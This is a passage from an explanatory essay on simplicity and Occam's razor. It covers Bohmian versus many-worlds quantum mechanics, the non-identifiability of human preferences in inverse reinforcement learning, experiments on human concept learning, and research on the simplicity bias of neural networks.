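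On the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wave function and its equation are all there is. Both parts are real, and each contains a version of the experimenter. Bohmian mechanics, which Louis de Broglie began in the 1920s and David Bohm developed in 1952, keeps the same wave function and the same equation. It adds particles that always have definite positions, and a guiding equation for their velocities:

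$$v = \frac{\hbar}{m}\,\mathrm{Im}\,\frac{\nabla\psi}{\psi}.$$

It also assumes that the initial positions are distributed according to $|\psi|^2$, the usual quantum probabilities. The particles end up in only one part of the wave function, and that part gives the result of the measurement.

*An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation* (2008) distinguishes ontological simplicity, which means less stuff and fewer types of it, from structural simplicity, which means a less complex theory. Many worlds is structurally simpler than Bohm's theory because it has one law instead of two. It also needs fewer types of thing because it has no separate particles. But it has vastly more worlds, which many people would count as a great deal of extra stuff.

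Brown and Wallace (2008), in *Solving the measurement problem*, argue that Bohm's particles are superfluous. They begin with a measurement whose result is certain, say "left". The wave function then has a single part, in which the instrument reads "left", and physicists usually accept that this part alone accounts for the result. Now suppose that the result could be "left" or "right", so that the wave function has a part for each. There is as much reason as before to count the "left" part as a result, and putting the particles in the "right" part doesn't change that. So the particles do not help explain why measurements have results.

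According to Brown and Wallace, the only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that the wave function is enough even when the result is certain. The physicist Peter Holland does deny this, holding that a wave function alone has no feature that amounts to a definite pointer position. If he is right, the particles are necessary, and Occam's razor gives no reason to remove them. The two sides disagree about what a theory has to explain, but they can still agree completely about how to apply the razor.

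Valentini (2008), in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory*, objects that critics of this kind do not judge Bohm's theory on its own terms, under which, he argues, the alternative branches are only mathematical. *Comment on Valentini, "De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory"* (2009) does not accept this argument and still suggests that the particles may be unnecessary. Valentini later used Ockham's razor himself, in a passage quoted in *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017). If every possible set of Bohmian paths were a real world, he wrote, the worlds would evolve without affecting one another, and the razor would favour keeping just one. This is a good argument against a multiverse of Bohmian paths, but a weaker one against Everett, whose worlds are parts of the wave function that Bohm also keeps. Bohm's theory clearly posits less than Everett's only if the wave function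 is something like a law rather than a thing, as some Bohmians believe.

The ranking by program length depends on what the program has to output. A program that outputs the whole evolving wave function needs the Schrödinger equation and an initial state. One that outputs a Bohmian history also needs the guiding equation and the initial positions. Many worlds therefore has the shorter program. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* quotes a similar defence of multiverses, which holds that people are really bothered by the information needed to specify all the unseen worlds.

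But suppose the program has to output what one experimenter sees in 100 measurements, each with two equally likely results. The many-worlds program then needs about 100 bits to pick out the right branch from $2^{100}$, and the Bohmian program needs about 100 bits to fix the initial positions precisely enough to produce those results. Many worlds loses most of its advantage and keeps only a lead of roughly the length of the guiding equation. That is probably short, but a few bits are enough to settle a tie. Counting computation time would not help the Bohmian program either, because it has to calculate the wave function before it can calculate the particles' velocities.

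### How far the two theories are tied

Tumulka (2017), in *Bohmian Mechanics*, states that observers in a Bohmian universe would see results with exactly the usual quantum probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohmian Mechanics*, the theory accounts for everything that nonrelativistic quantum mechanics covers, from spectral lines to superconductivity. So if the initial positions follow $|\psi|^2$, Bohm's theory and many worlds are exactly tied in that domain. Valentini allows for other initial distributions, under which Bohm's theory would make new predictions. Nobody has observed such a departure, but because it is possible, his version's tie with many worlds is only provisional.

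Wallace (2022), in *The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined*, argues that there is no tie. Much of modern physics depends on quantum field theory, which describes light and the creation of particles. Nobody has successfully extended Bohm's theory to the interacting fields that experiments involve. Even the standard quantitative explanation of why the sky is blue requires field theory. Wallace argues that this gap matters especially for Bohm's theory because the theory explains a measurement by describing the whole apparatus, including the positions of its pointers.

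Wallace's argument seems right about today's theories. They are not tied if one of them makes no prediction about most of the evidence. But a successful Bohmian field theory could restore the tie, so the argument doesn't show that we will never need simplicity to choose between them.

A group at the University of Twente recently tested the particles' motion more directly. They sent light along a narrow channel towards a potential step, a region that particles with too little energy could not enter in classical physics. A second channel ran beside the first from the step onwards. The researchers inferred a speed from how quickly the light spread into the second channel with distance. They got several thousand kilometres per second even in the forbidden region, where the guiding equation implies that particles are almost at rest. In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics* (2025), Klaers,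 Sharoglazova and Puplauskis accept that Bohm's theory predicts the measured densities, and object only to the guiding equation as a law of motion.

Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet (2025), in *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"*, deny that the experiment challenges Bohmian mechanics. The experimenters calculated a speed from densities, on which Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics agree, so the result cannot favour either theory. Drezet and colleagues consider this speed a different quantity from the velocity of Bohm's particles in the forbidden region, which they estimate at about 30 kilometres per second after allowing for light leaking out of the apparatus.

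Drezet and colleagues have the better argument about the tie, but their opponents, Klaers and colleagues, point out that one can construct an unlimited number of theories that also tie. The guiding equation comes from a flow of probability, $j$. Adding any flow $k$ that never builds up or drains away at any point ($\nabla \cdot k = 0$) changes the particles' paths but leaves the density the same. Choosing Bohm's original equation from among these theories also requires a judgment of simplicity, or some other reason that does not come from the observed densities.

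### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

People often explain behaviour by combining goals with a way of pursuing them. Someone who buys coffee every morning probably likes coffee, but she might instead dislike it and be very bad at getting what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's goals from behaviour automatically. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity cannot be used to choose between explanations like these.

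In Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions, a policy $\pi$ gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\dot\pi$ if $p(R) = \dot\pi$. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. All compatible pairs are therefore exactly tied, and observing more of the person's behaviour cannot break the tie.

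Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to take a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. A person's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function as a description of what she wants. Whatever an assistant does to help her, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

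Some very strange pairs of planner and reward function are also very simple, so the obvious remedy, a simplicity prior, may not rule them out. In the table, $R_\pi$ gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner $p_g$ always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a minus sign in front of a planner means that it reverses the sign of every reward.

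| Pair | What the coffee drinker wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $(\dot p, \dot R)$ | Coffee, among other things | Fairly well, with human mistakes |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By following a fixed rule for every situation |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does | By taking the most rewarding action |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To do anything else | By taking the least rewarding action |
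| $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$ | To avoid coffee, among other things | As badly as the first planner chooses well |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. Given any compatible pair, a short program can find the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy. So the shortest program for a degenerate pair can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair. The same result is even easier to show for the last row, which takes only two minus signs to build.

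### What the constant leaves open

"Not much longer" means at most $c$ bits longer, where $c$ is the most that any of these constructions adds to the length of any pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its $c$ seems intuitively low enough. They acknowledge that the result fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the intended pair as the single bit 0.

The constant matters more than their conclusion implies, because no data can outweigh even a small difference in length between exactly tied pairs. If the two minus signs add 10 bits, a simplicity prior favours the ordinary explanation over its negative by about 1,024 to 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair.

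Those 10 bits probably have little to do with coffee, though. Engineers often describe goals as costs to minimise rather than rewards to maximise, and the last row of the table is the ordinary explanation written in that notation. That row becomes dangerous when someone mistakes the second part of the pair for a reward and builds a machine to maximise it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. They argue that it has to specify the exact size of every human bias, which the degenerate pairs do not. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so the intended pair must include many choices that the policy does not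 settle. Finally, thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for finding the intended pair.

One reply is that these arguments show the intended pair to be complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest way of producing the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that produces someone's behaviour is a million bits long and computes it from her real goals and planning habits. The pair in which she wants nothing can include that whole program in its planner, but this takes perhaps 20 extra bits, so the simplicity prior favours her real goals by about a million to one. Now suppose that another program produces the same behaviour with 100 fewer bits and without mentioning goals, perhaps by simulating her nerve cells. The pair in which she wants nothing can use that program instead, which makes it 80 bits shorter than the intended pair.

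Another reply is that the same argument would make simplicity useless for finding the laws of nature, which few people believe. One can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, or into an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that happens. But physicists can make most of their predictions with any split that gives the right results, whereas anyone who wants to help a person needs to know which part is the goal.

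The conjecture is plausible but unproved. The shortest program that describes a brain seems unlikely to divide neatly into one list of goals and one method of pursuing them. If it doesn't, the program will not reveal what the person wants, even if it predicts everything she does.

Changing the measure does not help much. Armstrong and Mindermann extend their result to Levin's time-penalised complexity. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself, so a penalty on time leaves it almost as simple as before. The greedy planner can avoid the slow work of checking every possible action against the policy if it can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but it does not exclude a combination that divides the possible situations into two groups and uses a different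 degenerate pair for each.

### Extra assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational. People constantly judge one another's goals and often agree, so they presumably share assumptions of this kind. Listening to what people say about their own goals doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because speech is also behaviour. An observer who treats "I wish I exercised more" as a report of a goal is already assuming that people are usually sincere and know what they want.

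The commonest assumption is that people choose nearly optimally, with some randomness. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it in both economics and machine learning. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in situation $s$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

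where a larger $\sigma$ means more random choices. This can work well in practice. Researchers used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

The formula can be read in two ways. In the economists' version, people always choose the best action, and their choices look random only because the observer cannot see passing changes in their tastes. In the machine-learning version, people value randomness for its own sake. Rawat and Rust show that the two versions give exactly the same probabilities, so even with this assumption, people's choices cannot show which version describes what goes on in their minds.

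A wrong assumption can also lead to confident mistakes. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains about the reward function under each of the most common models of behaviour, and gives precise conditions for how far a person can depart from each model before the inferences go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start instead with a planner that is close to rational and let it adapt to the person's systematic mistakes.

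They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to match his bet. If she wants money, she may have estimated from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she may have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but the two calculations use different information. An observer who could read Alice's mind like a computer program could tell which goal she had, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" was her estimate of that chance.

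## Whether people and neural networks favour simple hypotheses

The argument from simplicity to a shared ontology starts from the premise that capable learners favour simpler hypotheses. A learner must favour some hypotheses over others, because it is mathematically impossible to divide confidence equally among infinitely many. But this barely limits which hypotheses a learner favours, so we need experiments with people and neural networks to find out whether they favour simpler ones.

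### Why every prior must eventually decline

Suppose a learner considers every hypothesis that a finite string of bits can describe. Its probabilities add up to one, so at most a million hypotheses can have a probability of one in a million or more. There are about 1.07 billion strings of 30 bits. If each describes a different hypothesis, at least 99.9% of those hypotheses have a probability below one in a million. In general, the $2^L$ hypotheses of length $L$ have a total probability of at most one, so their average probability is

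$$\frac{1}{2^L}\sum_{|h|=L} P(h) \le 2^{-L}.$$

Every prior over such a list therefore declines, on the whole, as descriptions get longer, even if nobody designed it to favour simplicity.

This limit applies to averages, so it allows large exceptions. A learner can give half its probability to a single 30-bit hypothesis and almost none to anything shorter. It can also rearrange the probabilities of any finite number of hypotheses, because the probabilities only have to shrink far down the list.

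The limit also holds in every language, because the proof uses only the number of strings of each length. Any prior therefore declines on average with program length both on the ordinary machine and on the one that flips every bit after the tenth, even though an endless run of zeros ranks differently on the two. Every prior is a simplicity prior in some code, so every learner has a simplicity ordering, but two learners can rank all the hypotheses that anyone will ever compare in opposite orders.

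### How people learn rules and judge shapes

In psychology, the simplicity principle is the idea that people seek simple explanations of what they perceive. *Perceptual estimation obeys Occam's razor* associates it with Nick Chater, Paul Vitányi and Jacob Feldman. The paper also cites evidence that people sort what they see into a few categories and add a new one only when what they see changes radically.

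In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) tested how complexity affects learning. He showed people drawings of amoebas that varied in three or four features, such as the size and shading of their nuclei, with two options for each feature. In each round, participants saw all the members and non-members of a new species for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified the same amoebas one at a time.

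Feldman measured the complexity of a rule by counting how many times features appear in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The rule "large" has a complexity of 1, and "large and dark, or small and light" has a complexity of 4. Across 215 people and 41 types of rule, accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. These two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

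The measure also accounted for an older result. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six types of rule about three features. They found the first type easiest, then the second, then three types of about equal difficulty, and the sixth hardest. Feldman calculated their complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches this order.

The match depends on the words the formulas may use. The hardest of the six rules picks out objects with an even number of the three features. Its formula mentions features ten times if it can use only "and", "or" and "not", but only three times if it can also use a single word for "one or the other but not both". One of the three middling rules also shrinks to three mentions with that extra word, yet people find that rule easier than the hardest one. So people seem to treat the extra word as less basic than "and".

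Later studies used the same reasoning to investigate which ideas are basic in human thought. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* shows that different sets of basic operations predict different learning curves, and that people's answers best fit a set with more operations than logic strictly needs. Charles Kemp proposed that people generalise over objects more readily than over features, and a learning experiment supported this. In effect, these studies measure part of the human reference machine, which other learners need not share.

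Feldman's experiment is only indirect evidence about tie-breaking. Participants saw every amoeba with the correct label, so they never had to choose between rules that fitted equally well. The experiment shows which rules are hard to learn, but not whether people avoid those rules when an easier one also fits. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept.

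*Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, a study of how people learn numerical relationships that change without warning, comes closer to a real tie. When the relationship was constant, a sloping line or a curve could have mimicked it, but the analysis gave the constant model the highest probability. That analysis used Bayesian model selection, which already penalises flexible models, so the result may partly reflect the method.

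The clearest evidence that people favour simple hypotheses comes from *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 202 participants saw two shapes and ten scattered dots, and had to decide which shape contained the source of the dots. Suppose one shape is a single point, the other is a line, and the centre of the dots lies halfway between them. The line is more flexible, so the Occam factor makes an ideal Bayesian slightly favour the point.

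In a second experiment, new participants just had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots, so preferring the simpler shape could only reduce their accuracy. The table shows the average strength of the preference for four kinds of simplicity, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the ideal preference for the first task.

| Kind of complexity | Which shape produced the dots? | Which shape is closer? |
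|---|---|---|
| Number of dimensions | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness (an effect of the shape's geometry) | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People's aversion to extra dimensions was more than four times as strong as the Occam factor justified, and about half of it remained when the factor was irrelevant. Such an excess would break ties, unlike the Occam factor itself. People also gave too little weight to volume, and individuals varied widely. So people seem to have a bias towards simplicity, but it is their own mixture of several kinds and differs from the one statistics prescribes.

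Piasini and colleagues also trained neural networks on both tasks. Those trained on the first task learned nearly ideal preferences, while those trained on the second had almost none. The networks learned whatever policy their training rewarded. To find out which functions networks favour when several fit the training data, researchers have studied untrained networks.

### Random weights and simple functions

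A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each setting of the weights and offsets makes the network compute some function, and many settings produce the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from settings to functions the parameter-function map. If someone picks the settings at random, the probability of a function is the share of settings that produce it. This resembles the Solomonoff prior, with random settings in place of a random program.

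Even a single unit with random weights is much more likely to compute some functions than others. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if their weighted sum plus an offset is positive. If the two weights and the offset are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit outputs "yes" for all four possible inputs in 27.7% of draws, because a large positive offset is often enough. It outputs "yes" exactly when both inputs are 1 in only 1.5% of draws, because this requires a negative offset that outweighs each weight alone but not their sum.

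The preference also depends on how the inputs are written. "Neither input is 1" has the same complexity as "both inputs are 1" on Feldman's measure, but the unit computes the first 4.2% of the time, almost three times as often as the second. With inputs of −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the two functions would be equally common.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so a function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) such lists. A prior could give all these functions the same probability, so the argument about infinite lists does not apply here. With that prior, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion random networks would be less than one in a billion billion.

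The researchers sampled up to ten billion networks and found that some functions came up again and again. A simple formula fits the frequencies well:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}},$$

where $r$ is a function's rank. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to sample, the probabilities span about 39 powers of ten.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. This agrees with a general limit,

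$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on the function. The limit prevents complex functions from being common, but it does not by itself make every simple function common.

Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results. Essentially the same measure predicted how hard people found Feldman's rules, so people and these networks have something in common. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the measures differ in which regularities they detect. There could easily be many disagreements about functions of similar complexity, even with a correlation over 39 powers of ten.

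### What happens when the bias is weaker

Networks might favour simple functions but learn well for some other reason. The ideal test would change only the bias towards simplicity, which is difficult in networks that use the ReLU activation function. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, because larger initial weights weaken the bias towards simplicity in tanh networks.

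Their networks also had seven inputs, but ten layers of 40 units. The researchers drew the initial weights from bell curves with standard deviations from 1 to 8 and took 100 million samples to estimate the priors. They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, networks with a standard deviation of 8 made significantly more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fitted the training data would do no better than chance.

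What makes this result surprising is that the weaker bias was still enormous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}.$$

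When $a = 1$, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. When $a = 0.9$, the functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 20. A learner can therefore favour each simple function over each complex one and still nearly always end up with a complex one. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks with smaller initial weights were close to $a = 1$.

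*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a similar pattern for images. Larger initial weights made networks worse at recognising handwritten digits and small photographs. The difference shrank when the researchers made the task more complex by giving 25% or 50% of the training images wrong labels. They could weaken the bias towards simple functions but not significantly strengthen it. They also note that too strong a bias could make complex functions hard to find.

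### The components that produce the bias

The tanh experiments show that a network's bias depends on its initial weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many designs and concluded that neural networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. They gave each network random weights, recorded its output over a grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed.

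Networks with ReLU nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Complexity fell with layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard range, and with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It rose when networks multiplied internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do. The number of units in each layer had no effect.

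The group also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up waves of every frequency with random strengths, so its output looks like noise before training. Ordinary training methods can fit it to data, but its predictions for new cases are practically useless. A network evidently needs some bias to learn, though not necessarily one that favours simplicity.

Teney and colleagues showed this with a task in which networks had to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15, divide the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and determine whether the remainder was at most half the divisor. With smaller divisors, the answer alternates more rapidly as the sum increases. A ReLU network could learn all the training examples in each version but predicted new cases well only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had adjusted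 the level of complexity the networks favoured.

Their next study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), looked for similar cases in practical problems by having a program design a new activation function for each dataset. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed the function to improve predictions on held-out data. For image classification, this produced a function very close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant of ReLU. The standard simplicity bias therefore seems well suited to such tasks, although *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that its role varies even among types of image task.

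More complex functions worked better on other kinds of problem. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which divide cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees by producing similarly sharp boundaries. On 22 arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, networks using a single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks.

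In one experiment, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. Either half was enough to predict the label, so the two cues were tied on the training data. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, which is the simpler cue. Other activation functions shifted the networks towards the photograph, but with enough training the networks again relied mainly on the digit. So both the activation function and the length of training can affect how a network breaks a tie.

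Teney and colleagues accept that a bias towards simplicity works very well on average. But on some real tasks, they found that a learner with a weaker bias did better, which counts against the stronger view that a capable learner must always favour simple functions.

### Weight space or gradient descent

Nearly all practical networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent may find simple functions just because they occupy most of the weight space that fits the data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed this after drawing random weights until a network fit its training data, a method they called "guess and check". These networks seemed to predict new cases about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

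Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that similarity to a poor choice of initial weights. They trained 2,000 networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7 from 16 images. With Chiang's initial weights, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. Those weights were so large that training practically stopped as soon as a network fitted the data. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve.

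Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider helped gradient descent but had little effect on guess and check, while making them deeper harmed both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth in matrix factorisation, a simpler problem that theorists often use as a model of neural networks. The two studies disagree about depth, so neither pattern holds for all neural networks.

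Guess and check is too slow with more than a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore used a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings give each level of accuracy without listing them all. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1 to make this manageable. The table shows results for their basic network, which sorted images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common accuracy on new images among the settings that fit the training data.

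| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes more important as data accumulate. This could explain why Peleg and Hein, who used a few images, reached a different conclusion from a later study that used much larger datasets and supported the volume hypothesis.

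The gap in points may exaggerate the trend, however, because both methods have less room to improve as they become more accurate. With 30 digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's advantage grew by that measure. On the clothing images, its advantage shrank by both measures, with the ratio of errors falling from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that networks with weights of −1 and 1 differ considerably from those in practical use.

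Architecture and training probably both contribute to the bias towards simple functions. Random weights favour them in common architectures, and gradient descent often finds better functions than a random choice among those that fit the data. Penalising large weights during training can add a further preference. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small is a very strong prior for functions with short programs, but notes that program length depends on the language. Two networks with the same architecture may therefore have different biases if they are trained differently.

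### Whether different architectures share the preference

The "no free lunch" theorems state that all learners do equally well on average over every possible set of labels. But almost all of these sets are random noise, since fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the broadest claim about shared bias. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, they argue that real data are far simpler than noise, and that very different neural networks share a preference for simple data.

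One of their tests used convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and the networks still predicted well. Their explanation uses a guarantee for functions that can be compressed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate $R$ on new cases satisfies

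$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K_p(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the error rate on $n$ training cases and $K_p(h)$ is the length of a self-delimiting program for the function. A function with an 8,000-bit program and 50,000 training cases, for example, has at most a 1% chance of doing over 24 percentage points worse on new cases than on old ones. The guarantees for the convolutional networks were close to their actual error rates.

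This is good evidence that the networks found compressible functions in an unfamiliar domain, but weaker evidence that different learners measure simplicity the same way, because the guarantee holds for any programming language chosen before seeing the data. Teney's results also show that a network can generalise well on tabular data and still have a less suitable bias than a decision tree.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i) \times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially less probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions gave more probability to simple sequences than its smaller ones did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they ran a simpler test on an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model.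 With random weights, GPT-2 produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones, and training strengthened the preference.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues confirmed the result for untrained GPT-2 and then altered the model, generating 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (the units of text that a language model handles) for each design. Replacing the usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex. The preference that Goldblum and colleagues found therefore holds for the standard design but not for every possible language model.

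Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers arrived at the popular neural network components by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, today's architectures may prefer the same hypotheses partly because of this common history, and their agreement is weaker evidence about learners that developed separately. But evolution also selected brains that worked in a fairly simple world, so a similar process could have shaped them independently.

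Even if all learners preferred simple hypotheses, they could still disagree a lot about which one to choose. A learner that considers only the billion simplest 128-bit strings excludes nearly all 128-bit strings. A second learner could consider the same billion in the opposite order, and both would still strongly favour simple strings over random ones. These experiments compare a network's outputs with random noise, so they cannot reveal such a difference.

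Goldblum and colleagues themselves describe one reason to expect differences. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many algorithms that have short programs. They fail on some simple recursive problems, or learn shortcuts that don't work on new cases. A rule with a very short program may therefore be simple for a computer that can run a loop for as long as necessary, but impossible for a transformer to compute in the fixed number of steps it has.

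## How architecture and training decide between equally good fits

To test whether different learners choose the same simple function, researchers can train them on examples that two known rules fit equally well, then try them on examples where the rules disagree. If the learners measure simplicity in nearly the same way, they should mostly follow the same rule. Experiments with random weights are less direct and cannot show whether different learners would make the same choice between two simple functions.

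### Two rules for forming an English question

To turn "the newts do see my yak" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb "do" to the front. "The newts do see my yak who does fly" has two auxiliaries, and the speaker moves "do", which is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's auxiliary. Both examples therefore fit a linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", and a hierarchical rule, "move the main clause's auxiliary". The sentence "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" breaks the tie. The hierarchical rule gives "do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" and the linear rule gives "don't the newts who fly do see my yak?"

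Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that break the tie, yet they all learn the hierarchical rule, so people must have an innate bias towards it. Some linguists dispute how rare these questions are. Neural networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can leave such questions out of the training data.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, did this with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a memory after each word. They tested simple recurrent networks (SRNs), gated recurrent units (GRUs) and long short-term memory units (LSTMs), each with three versions of attention, a mechanism that lets the network use its earlier memories while it writes the output. Location-based attention selects memories without using their contents, while content-based attention uses the contents to select them. The networks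 often garbled the rest of the question, so the researchers scored only its first word. The table shows the median, over 100 runs, of how often that word was the main clause's auxiliary.

| Memory unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed to learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

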